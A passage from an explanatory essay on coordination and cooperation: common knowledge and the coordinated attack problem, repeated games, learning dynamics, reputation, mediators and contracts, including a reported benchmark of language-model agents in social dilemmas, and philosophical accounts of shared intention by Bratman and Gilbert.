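High probability isn't always enough, however. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the generals have gone home and meet every weekend somewhere on the main street of the first general's town. Both prefer to meet at the open-air bar at one end in dry weather and at the restaurant at the other end in wet weather, and each wants to be as close as possible to the other. The first general sees the weather, but the second has only a forecast, which is right 99% of the time. If the second general goes all the way to the bar when the forecast is dry and to the restaurant when it is wet, the first general's best choice on a dry day is to stand 1% of the way towards the restaurant, in case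 the forecast was wrong. The second general then has a reason to move a little towards the middle as well. Each adjustment shrinks the distance between the dry-weather spot and the wet-weather spot by 2%, and the adjustments end only when the two spots are the same, so the generals have to ignore the weather and always meet in one place.

If they could meet only at the bar or the restaurant, neither would switch to the other place over a 1% risk, so the plan would hold. Having few options therefore helps. Morris and Shin think this may be one reason why many real conventions are so simple.

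### Doubting that the other is rational

Lederman gives up the fourth assumption instead, after first showing what follows from it. Suppose that a general attacks only if he believes the other will, and that a general who attacks believes he is attacking. Suppose also that the generals commonly believe both of these things, where common belief is defined like common knowledge but with "believes" in place of "knows". If both attack, then each believes that both are attacking. Each also believes that the other meets the two assumptions, so each can conclude that the other believes this too. Repeating the step gives every further level of belief. The generals therefore attack only if they commonly believe that they will, and no number of messages can create that common belief.

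Lederman takes this as a reason to reject the assumptions. Attacking after a few messages can plainly make sense, so if common belief in rationality implies that it can't, people who attack don't have that common belief, though they may still be perfectly rational. He imagines two generals who have never met, each of whom thinks the other might be a fanatic who would attack regardless. Each sends a note saying he will attack only if he believes the other will. After a few such notes, they can believe each other to be rational, and believe that the other believes it, without having every further level of such belief. Lederman shows that the generals can have any finite number of these levels and still attack without common belief that they will.

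In the email game, suppose Bob's computer has sent one reply and he has heard nothing more. He thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann is reckless and acts as soon as her computer has sent a message, and a 40% chance that she waits until it has sent two. The chance that it has sent two is 0.4975, so the chance that she acts is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4975, or about 80%. This is above the two thirds Bob needs for acting to be worthwhile, and acting gives him about 3.97 on average. Any chance above about 34% that Ann is reckless would be enough.

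Neither player has to be reckless. In Lederman's model, which uses slightly different numbers, both players can be rational and certain that the other is rational, and still act once each has sent two messages, because one of them thinks it likely that the other suspects recklessness. This solves the paradox, but it depends on the players not knowing each other too well. In the email game, each player only has a reason to be slightly more cautious than they expect the other to be. Only players who can follow this reasoning through every step, each sure that the other is doing the same, end up never acting. This counts against the view that cooperation needs deep insight into the other party, because here complete insight into each other's rationality prevents it.

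Lederman doesn't insist that common knowledge of rationality is the assumption to drop, since dropping other assumptions about what the players commonly know would also solve the problem. But he points to experiments in which models of people who reason only a few steps ahead predict choices better than models that assume common knowledge of rationality.

### Whether anyone has common knowledge

Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that two people who look at the same thing in each other's presence don't have common knowledge of it, even though they seem to. In his example, two ideal reasoners called Roman and Columba are on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. Each wins $1,000 if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm. A player who presses alone pays $100, and both pay $100 if they both press when the mast isn't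 taller than 100 cm.

Roman and Columba are looking at a mast that is obviously taller than 100 cm. People's eyes differ slightly, so if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. He also knows that if it does, then for all she knows it looks 298 cm tall to him. After 200 such steps, the chain reaches a possibility in which the mast looks only 100 cm tall, so they don't have common knowledge that it is taller than that. Each may still know their own mind perfectly, because the argument requires only a little ignorance of the other's mind at each step.

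Lederman finds weak the more familiar objection that no finite mind could hold the infinitely many beliefs that common knowledge requires. He knows, without infinite effort, that there isn't exactly one unicorn, that there aren't exactly two, and so on for every number.

Roman and Columba can both press. Once a player is sure that the mast is tall enough, pressing is worthwhile if the other has more than a one in eleven chance of pressing. If the fine were larger than the prize, two ideal reasoners could find it harder to cooperate. Morris and Shin cite a result by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme that players who each get a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs are in much the same position as players with endless confirmations. Ordinary people would surely still press, which again suggests that they don't reason about each other in this way.

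### What players must know to be in equilibrium

Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) showed that much less than common knowledge of the game, of the players' rationality or of their strategies is enough for a Nash equilibrium. Many game theorists had thought that such common knowledge was required in general, and Aumann and Brandenburger had both written along these lines.

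If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is a best response to the others. Nobody has to know that anyone else is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game that has the same payoffs as Hi-Lo. Rowena and Colin are both rational, and both choose Low, each knowing that the other will. Their choices form an equilibrium even though Rowena thinks Colin is as likely to be irrational as rational.

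Players often can't know what the others will do and have only a conjecture, which is a probability for each of the others' possible actions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player conjectures that the other is equally likely to show either side. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that the conjectures in a two-player game form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures.

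To prove this, suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose a particular action. He knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are, and what she expects of him, so the action must be one of her best responses to what she expects. The same is true of any action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose. Each conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

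With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players must have a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. They must all know the payoffs and that everyone is rational, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Then any two players agree about what a third will do, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger show with an example that mutual knowledge of the conjectures isn't enough to guarantee equilibrium among three players. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses between a safe payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. But suppose Matt's information leads him to think the coins will match three times in four, even though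 each coin is equally likely to show either side. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players know each other's conjectures, and their rationality is common knowledge, but they are not in equilibrium. The example can be extended so that everyone knows that everyone knows the conjectures, and so on to any finite number of levels, without guaranteeing equilibrium.

None of these conditions requires a player to know how another player reasons. In the simplest case, players need to know only each other's next action. In the other cases, they need to know each other's payoffs and beliefs, and the only fact they need about each other's decision process is that it picks a best response to those beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car who knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and knows what those statistics are.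 She therefore knows what he expects of her without any insight into him as a person.

It is less clear how players usually come to know each other's expectations. Aumann and Brandenburger grant that even knowing what others will do is "a strong assumption", and they offer the car buyer only to show that a player can sometimes know what another expects. Their theorems also give no reason to expect a good equilibrium. Two stag hunters who are each certain that the other will hunt hares satisfy every condition, and each gets 3 when they could have had 4. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also end up in an equilibrium by accident.

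### Experiments on shared and common knowledge

People cooperate more when they have common knowledge, or at least something that looks like it. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In each pair of participants, one played a butcher and the other a baker. Each could work alone for a smaller but certain profit, or they could work together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together paid more only if both did it, as in a stag hunt.

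The researchers varied what players knew on a day when working together would pay. With private knowledge, a player knew that conditions were good but not whether the partner knew. Two conditions tested shared knowledge. In one, the player also knew that the partner knew. In the other, the player also knew that the partner knew that the player knew. For common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone. Thomas said in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15% of players tried to work together with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge.

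The loudspeaker made a large difference, but many players cooperated without common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* puts cooperation at just under half for both kinds of shared knowledge, whereas players who reasoned like the two generals would have worked alone in both cases. The extra layer of knowledge in the third condition also seems to have mattered little, since the rates were similar.

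Bolander and colleagues designed a game that heavily penalizes this willingness. Two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both receive a penalty up to 921 times larger than the one for meeting successfully.

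Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to the office, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should go there too, because the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and reason this way. The same argument works all the way back to 8:10. A pair could agree to have coffee only before a set time, such as 8:30, but sometimes one will arrive just before it and the other just after. If all six pairs of arrival times are equally likely, any such rule fails one time in six.

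Across three experiments with 802 people, Bolander and colleagues found that participants tried to meet in the canteen even with very little shared knowledge, and kept trying after heavy penalties. The 122 students among them played without real money, but the other 680 could lose most of a $10 bonus. Lederman is right that acting on a few layers of shared knowledge can be sensible, but in this game it was often a costly mistake, mostly because of the payoffs. A one-in-six chance of failure is too risky when failure is hundreds of times worse than playing safe.

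If people don't count layers of knowledge, they may be responding to how public an event is. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) had 60 people read stories about Edward and Sally. In one story, Edward and Sally see a car crash, either while standing together or with one of them learning separately that the other saw it. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. When the event was public, they were 87.7% certain on average that he knew about it. For thoughts of the form "Sally knows that I know", certainty was 76.2% with two layers and fell only to 72.5% with six.

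The researchers also showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. When the event was public, 63.3% said yes, compared with 23.3% when only one of the two characters knew what the other had seen. In a second study, 57 people watched animated films of a coffee spill in a library, and 89.5% said yes for a public spill, compared with 17.5% for one that each character saw privately. These mistakes are easy to make. While designing the study, two of the three researchers credited a character with one layer too many, and the third caught the error.

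De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people infer common knowledge from public events. That fits their results, but the studies measured what people think about characters in a story, not whether such thoughts lead them to cooperate. The researchers point out that corals coordinate the release of their eggs and sperm by the light of the full moon without thinking about other corals. Lederman makes a similar objection to the butcher and baker experiments. He thinks that players respond to information being out in the open, and that the results do not show that they have common knowledge in the strict sense.

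He proposes that people coordinate by relying on how others have acted in similar situations. A baker who has seen butchers respond to the loudspeaker on other mornings can expect this butcher to do the same, and doesn't need to work out what he thinks she thinks.

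## Repetition, reputation and contracts

A baker who will deal with the same butcher again next week can influence what he does as well as predict it. She can refuse to work with him again if he lets her down, so he has a reason to turn up if he values her future help. This incentive works the same way whether he is kind or calculating, and even if he is a machine.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

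Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) point out that the prediction of mutual defection changes when the players meet over several rounds. Suppose each round has the same payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects). After every round, each player sees what the other did. Each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction w of the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away at w², and so on. w reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be another round. For a perfectly patient player who always has an 80% chance of another round, w is 0.8.

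Suppose the partner uses permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The later losses add up to 2(w + w² + w³ + …) = 2w/(1 − w), which is at least as large as the initial gain of 2 if w is at least one half.

Tit-for-tat retaliates for only one round after each defection, so the other player has another way to exploit it. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 once and 1 from then on, so a weight of one half is again enough to deter that. But a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − w²) in total, while steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if 3(1 + w) is at least 5, so w must be at least two thirds.

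These requirements are modest, because if w comes only from the chance of another round, a weight of one half means the game lasts two rounds on average, and two thirds means three. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than permanent retaliation, which helps when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 each per round, whereas two players who retaliate permanently drop to 1 each and stay there.

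However, the players must not know which round will be the last. If they do, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in the last round whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium even when the game has no fixed end. Suppose w is 0.8 and each player chooses at the start between permanent retaliation and always defecting. Their total payoffs are as follows.

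| | Permanent retaliation | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| Always defect | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt. A player does better with permanent retaliation if the chance that the other player also chooses it is above one in seven, whereas the stag hunter needed a chance of three in four. When w is only one half, the player would have to be certain that the other will choose permanent retaliation too.

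Each player needs to see the other's past actions in order to respond to them, and needs some reason to think that the other responds to payoffs. A player can't deter a partner who is indifferent to losses or gives the future too little weight. Neither player needs to know why the other cares about its payoffs or how it chooses its moves. Perrault and Wilder's worry that a good record may have the wrong cause is less serious here, since a kind partner and a selfish one both have reason to keep cooperating as long as the incentive lasts.

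### Cooperating with a partner one has never heard of

Two people can reach a mutually beneficial arrangement while knowing much less than this. *Learning to cooperate without awareness in multiplayer minimal social situations* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2010) describes how Sidowski discovered this in the 1950s. He seated pairs of people in separate rooms with electrodes attached to their hands. Each person had two buttons and a display of their points, and tried to collect points and avoid shocks. One button gave points to the person in the other room, and the other button gave that person a shock. The buttons did not affect the person who pressed them, and neither person knew that the other existed.

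Sidowski called this the minimal social situation. Later researchers dropped the shocks and used only positive and negative points. After 200 rounds, people typically chose the rewarding button about 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from pressing at random. A few pairs settled on rewarding each other in every round. Interviews afterwards showed that the players had not guessed that anyone else was involved.

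In 1959 the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley suggested that players keep a choice that was rewarded and change one that was punished. Colman and colleagues give an example of how this rule could work. Every morning Alf gives his son either raisins or cheese sticks to take to school, and Beth gives her daughter either popcorn or peanuts. The parents don't know that the children share their snacks. Alf's son gets ill from peanuts and Beth's daughter gets ill from cheese.

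1. On Monday, Alf packs raisins and Beth packs peanuts. Alf's son gets ill and Beth's daughter is fine.
2. On Tuesday, Alf therefore switches to cheese, while Beth sticks with peanuts. Now both children get ill.
3. On Wednesday, both parents switch, Alf to raisins and Beth to popcorn. Both children are fine, so neither parent changes anything again.

It took two steps to get from harm on one side to lasting benefit on both, but it takes only one if both parents start with the harmful snack. Oddly, things have to get worse for Beth before they get better, because she changes only when her daughter gets ill.

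Real players learn more slowly than this. Colman and colleagues ran a computerised version with 85 students, who received five pence or nothing after each of 200 decisions. None of them guessed that other people's choices determined their pay. Cooperation rose slowly in the ten pairs. One standard statistical test of the rise narrowly missed significance, and only a more sensitive analysis of the whole series confirmed it. Players kept a rewarded choice more than twice as often as they dropped it, but followed the rule much less reliably after a round without a reward.

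Mitropoulos (2000) notes in *Learning under minimal information* that standard reinforcement learning does not predict that pairs will end up rewarding each other, although it has predicted behaviour well in other simple repeated games. A modified version of the keep-or-change rule does predict this.

Knowing about the partner made little difference. Sidowski told some participants that they and a person in another room controlled each other's points and shocks, and these participants cooperated no more than the others. A 1962 study by Kelley and co-authors found a small improvement. When Colman and colleagues told five pairs that their computers were linked, these pairs did slightly worse than the uninformed ones. Five pairs are too few to show that the information did harm, but Colman and colleagues suggest that it gave the players more false theories to test.

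The process also breaks down easily in larger groups. Suppose the players sit in a ring and each controls only the payoff of the next one. If they follow the rule exactly, groups of two, four, eight and so on always reach full cooperation. Three players do so only if they all start with the same choice, which happens one time in four when they choose at random. Otherwise they repeat the same cycle of choices forever. In the experiments, even groups of four showed no learning. In a larger ring, the effects of a choice pass through more players before they return to the one who made it, and one mistake along the way is enough to disrupt the feedback.

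Also, neither player in the minimal social situation gains by harming the other. The same rule can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if players treat 5 and 3 as rewards and 1 and 0 as punishments, but a partner who always defects can exploit it. Against such a partner, a player who follows the rule alternates between cooperating, which yields 0, and defecting, which yields 1, for an average of one half. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation. So people can manage without any knowledge of their partner when neither has a reason to take advantage, but relying on the rule without that knowledge is risky in a social dilemma.

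### What players can learn from each other's actions

More sophisticated learners keep track of what the others have done. For example, players can measure their regret, which is how much more they would have earned by replacing one action with another every time they used it. They then switch to the other action with a probability that grows with the regret. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), proved that if everyone learns this way, the long-run record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

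In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on a shared signal, and no player gains by ignoring their part of it if the others follow theirs. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red, so she does best to drive and the others do best to wait. Regret-based learners can reach such patterns without an external signal or knowledge of anyone else's payoffs, because the history of play serves as the signal.

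Players who try to minimize regret don't necessarily learn to cooperate. The only correlated equilibrium of the one-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. A player who calculates regret takes the partner's past moves as given, so every act of cooperation looks like a mistake. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the partner cooperated because the player did. Permanent retaliation and tit-for-tat rely on that connection.

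Nash equilibrium is harder to reach. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied players who adjust their strategies smoothly over time. They call an adjustment rule uncoupled if it may use the player's own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' payoffs. This restriction seems natural, since other players' actions are easier to observe than their reasons. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even when considering only games with a single Nash equilibrium.

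One of their examples has three players, each with two options. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks each option half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the new equilibrium has player 1 choosing the first option with probability, say, 0.52, while players 2 and 3 stay at one half. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must keep player 1 at 0.52 in the new game. But player 1's own payoffs and everything player 1 sees are the same in both games, so the rule must also keep player 1 at 0.52 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5. The same goes for the other two players. Because no player's own rule pulls a wrong probability back towards one half, it follows mathematically that some small departures from equilibrium grow.

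The result has limits, since some uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in particular kinds of games, including those where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, whenever the game has one. Not knowing the others' payoffs therefore makes learning harder, but some trial and error can make up for it.

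Hart and Mas-Colell point out that their uncoupled learners have the same information as the players in Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest theorem but may never reach an equilibrium, so reaching an equilibrium takes more than staying in one.

Even perfectly rational players can fail to learn to predict each other. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes two people, A and B, who play matching pennies every day. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

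Suppose A predicts from past rounds that B will probably play tails, so A plays tails for certain. If B is good at predicting A, she expects this and plays heads, which proves A wrong. Both can be good predictors only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when both options have exactly the same expected payoff. If B expected A to play heads with probability 0.127, for example, her payoffs from the four possible outcomes would have to make heads and tails equally good for her at exactly that probability. There are infinitely many possible payoffs, but only finitely many predictions that B could have formed by any given round, so the chance of an exact balance is zero.

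Foster and Young prove that this remains true when players plan ahead, however they learn from the observed moves. In games of this type with slightly uncertain payoffs, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other. The result is less relevant to cooperation than to conflict, because in matching pennies each player wins only if the other loses, so both have reason to be unpredictable, whereas two people carrying a table together want to be predictable. It still shows that a long record of someone's behaviour is not always enough to predict what they will do next, even if we know they are rational.

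### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Retaliation requires meeting the same partner again. If players change partners, reputation can replace retaliation, as long as players can look up how a new partner has behaved. But a player who defects to punish a defector looks like a defector too. Players can avoid this with a rule that someone loses good standing only by defecting on a partner in good standing. To apply the rule, they have to know what a partner did, to whom, what the other player had done before, and so on.

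Mediators and contracts can work even in a single round. A mediator is a trusted third party that plays for anyone who delegates their move to it, following a plan that everyone can see. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating pays 3 and defecting pays 1. If the partner doesn't, the mediator defects, so delegating pays the same as defecting. Delegating therefore never pays less than defecting, and a player can choose it without predicting what the partner will do. As with programs that read each other, cooperation depends on a plan that fixes the response to defection in advance.

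A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other 3.

| With the contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 2 would have this effect, because a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. The players only have to understand their own payoffs and trust that someone will enforce the contract.

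*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using agents based on six language models, all released by the end of 2025. The agents played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers can each gain by setting a price just below the other's. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and labelled the actions with neutral codes to make the agents less likely to rely on what they had read about famous games.

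- For repetition, the same agents kept playing together. Their prompts gave an 80% chance of another round and showed the last three rounds.
- For reputation, agents met new partners in each round. In one version they saw only the partner's recent record, and in a richer version they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- For mediation, each agent proposed a mediator, and the agents voted on the proposals. They then decided whether to delegate to the winner.
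- For contracts, the agents proposed and voted on payments attached to each action. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it.

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the richer form of reputation can all support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. Where the game continues over several rounds, this requires that another round be likely enough. In practice, the results differed a great deal. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate it for reputation, where agents kept changing partners.

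| Arrangement | Even mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, richer record | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection eliminated what little cooperation there was without any special arrangement, but strengthened cooperation under repetition, mediators or contracts, because models that played well under these rules also earned more. This is good evidence that the incentives themselves sustain the cooperation. Another language model classified the agents' written reasoning as mostly self-interest and thinking about equilibrium, with little concern for the common good.

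Results with repetition varied widely between games. Agents achieved 89% of the possible gain in the trust game and 77% in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 33% in the public goods game, where each agent had two partners. Three models often defected in the first round of that game, before they had seen any partner defect.

Reputation did badly, and the theory doesn't explain why. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. The richer records should make it easier to tell a punisher from an ordinary defector, but they made the results slightly worse. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the gain from 54% to 32%, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The agents often mentioned uncertainty about their partners' intentions. Perhaps they had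 trouble interpreting long histories involving strangers, so the incentive to maintain a good reputation had little influence on their choices.

An incentive works only on a partner who recognises it, so a partner's ability to understand the arrangement is one part of its decision process that still matters. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best option but then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". It achieved 24% of the possible gain with mediators, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each achieved over 85%.

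### Where incentives run out

All of these arrangements assume that each party has something to lose if cooperation ends. When the parties are very unequal, the stronger one may have little to lose. Suppose mutual defection pays the stronger player 2.9 instead of 1. If the weaker player retaliates permanently, the stronger one then loses only 0.1 per round, after an immediate gain of 2 from defecting. To deter the stronger player, w would have to be at least 20/21, which means an average of 21 rounds instead of two. If mutual defection pays the stronger player 3 or more, no amount of repetition will deter it.

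Contracts can also divide the gains unequally, because they allow payments between players. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 114% of what it would have gained from universal cooperation across the four games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Claude's results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. They also note that payments may not work when one party would have to give up something worth much less to the other, such as an object with sentimental value.

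Defection that nobody notices brings no retaliation. Suppose the partner detects each defection with probability q and then retaliates permanently. Each defection gains the player 2 but triggers the later loss only with probability q, so the weight w required for cooperation rises from one half to 1/(1 + q). With w at 0.8, the partner must catch at least one defection in four. As q approaches zero, the required weight approaches 1, so even a very patient player will cheat if detection is unlikely enough. Hidden defection is as much a problem for contracts, because nobody can collect a payment for an action they can't prove.

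If the parties meet only once, with no record, mediator or contract, they have no incentive to cooperate. The language models mostly defected in this situation, but people often cooperate. *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?*, an article on a Springer Nature research community site, gives the examples of leaving a tip far from home and paying for a book that would be easy to steal. It suggests that such cooperation may be a reversible habit. If so, a waiter serving a traveller who will never return may benefit from incentives that shaped her behaviour elsewhere, but he can't create those incentives or know whether the next customer has the habit.

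## Shared intentions and joint commitments

Incentives can make people's actions fit together without the people acting together. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered around a park all run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. They may take care not to collide, but each is only trying to stay dry. If a dance company performed exactly the same movements as part of a dance, the dancers would be acting together.

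Many philosophers think the difference is a shared intention, the state of mind or relation between minds that makes several people's acts something they do together. People who share an intention usually help each other when something goes wrong, while the runners have no particular reason to. If sharing an intention required deep knowledge of the other's mind, agents without that knowledge could only be like the runners.

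### Bratman's interlocking plans

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) explains shared intentions in terms of the ordinary intentions people use to plan their own lives. Someone who intends to visit her sister in Boston next month has to buy a ticket, can't buy one to Paris instead, and can decide later how to get from the airport to her sister's house. Bratman thinks two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if five conditions hold.

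1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston. To avoid a circular definition, "travel together" here can mean as little as being on the same plane.
2. Each intends that they get there partly because the other intends it too.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep this intention if the other does, and only if the other does, unless something else interferes.
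5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each can learn it from the evidence.

Two people don't share an intention just because each intends the joint result. In Bratman's example, two people each intend that they go to New York together, but one plans to take the other there at gunpoint in the boot of a car. Butterfill's *Joint Action* calls this going together "in the Mafia sense". The kidnapper's plan would work whatever the victim intended, so it fails the second condition.

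Plans mesh if it is possible to carry them all out. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one wants it all green and the other all purple, their plans don't mesh. Bratman allows such a clash as long as both intend to resolve it. Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, thinks even this requirement is too strong. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, but they misunderstand each other about where Jake should start. Each paints until they reach the other's work, and the house gets painted. They painted it together although their plans never quite meshed, so Ludwig suggests allowing a margin for error.

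On Bratman's account, people who act together need plans that mesh, but they can have different reasons for those plans. Schönherr (2018), in *Lucky joint action*, quotes Bratman's example of two people who paint a house together, one because he dislikes the colour and the other because she wants to get rid of the mildew. Members of rival parties can likewise pass a law together even though each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an activity may stop being shared if one person joins in only to control the other. Within those limits, each partner needs to know what the other intends and roughly how they mean to do it, but not why they intend it or how they came to decide.

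Bratman argues that people with such intentions will help each other if they are rational in the ordinary sense. If one traveller can't manage her luggage and the other intends that they both reach Boston, it would be irrational for him to leave her struggling. Szigeti, in *Review of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Agency*, objects that game theory has many cases where individually rational choices produce a bad result for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who intends that both stay silent can't consistently confess, but he can gain by abandoning the intention.

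Whether someone will abandon a shared plan depends on what ties his intention to his partner's. For two people planning a trip together, Bratman mentions three possible ties: the trip may be no fun alone, each may be unable to manage it alone, or they may have promised each other to go. Of these, only something like a promise could hold a player to his intention in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Gilbert's joint commitments

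The philosopher Margaret Gilbert raises a similar objection in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, her response to Bratman's lecture. She points out that people can cancel their personal intentions whenever they like, and she thinks that acting together rests on something more stable.

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, describes José and Marta, who are walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta can demand that he keep walking and rebuke him if he doesn't, but it isn't obvious that a bystander could do the same. If he wants to go home, he should get her agreement first instead of just announcing it. Gilbert concludes that he owes it to her to continue.

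She explains this by joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal if they have jointly committed themselves to pursue it as a body, which roughly means acting as a single agent with that goal would. Because they made the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone, and each has the authority to hold the other to it. This obligation isn't moral. If two people have set out to do something wicked, each can demand that the other carry on, although neither ought to make the demand or give in to it.

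A commitment can also have loose terms. If Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along for as long as it suits them both, she can stop whenever she wants.

Gilbert's view leaves even more room for private motives than Bratman's. Suppose Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank and José plans to complain about his knee, so neither intends to get there. Bratman's first condition fails, but Gilbert holds that they still have a collective goal and are still obligated to each other to walk there. Marta can therefore hold José to this obligation without knowing what he intends, but she can't predict from the commitment alone that he will reach the bank.

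To make a joint commitment, on Gilbert's account, each person must openly express that they are ready to be jointly committed, in conditions of common knowledge. This is demanding if taken strictly, because Lederman's argument about the sailboat's mast would also apply to a nod. It seems more plausible to require only that the nod be public in the everyday sense.

Bratman denies that acting together always involves obligations. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand, a novelist who praised selfishness, and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together because each intends that they play the piece and adjusts to the others. This is a good counterexample to the idea that coordination requires obligation, but all four players want the music to go well, so nobody is tempted to let the others down. In a social dilemma, somebody is tempted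 to do so, and an obligation can give people a reason to cooperate that their own plans don't.

### Whether the intentions must be common knowledge

Bratman's 1993 conditions for a shared intention included common knowledge of what both people intend. The best argument for this condition, which Bratman has made in a passage that Butterfill quotes, is that people need this knowledge to plan together. If two people are going to paint a house, each has to plan around what the other intends, and they can do this only if they know what it is. Knowing each other's intentions may not be enough. Suppose a woman will buy the paint only if her partner intends to bring the ladder, and he will bring it only if he thinks she intends to buy the paint. She then needs to know that he knows what she intends.

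This is a good argument for two or three layers of knowledge, but it doesn't show that the layers must go on forever or that knowledge is required. As with the two generals, a high probability would often be enough to act on.

Ludwig doubts that knowledge belongs in the definition. When the stakes are high, people may try to do something together even with little hope of success and little confidence that the others will persist. If they succeed in the way they intended, they have acted together without common knowledge. Adding a common knowledge condition still gives a sufficient set of requirements, but so would adding an irrelevant one.

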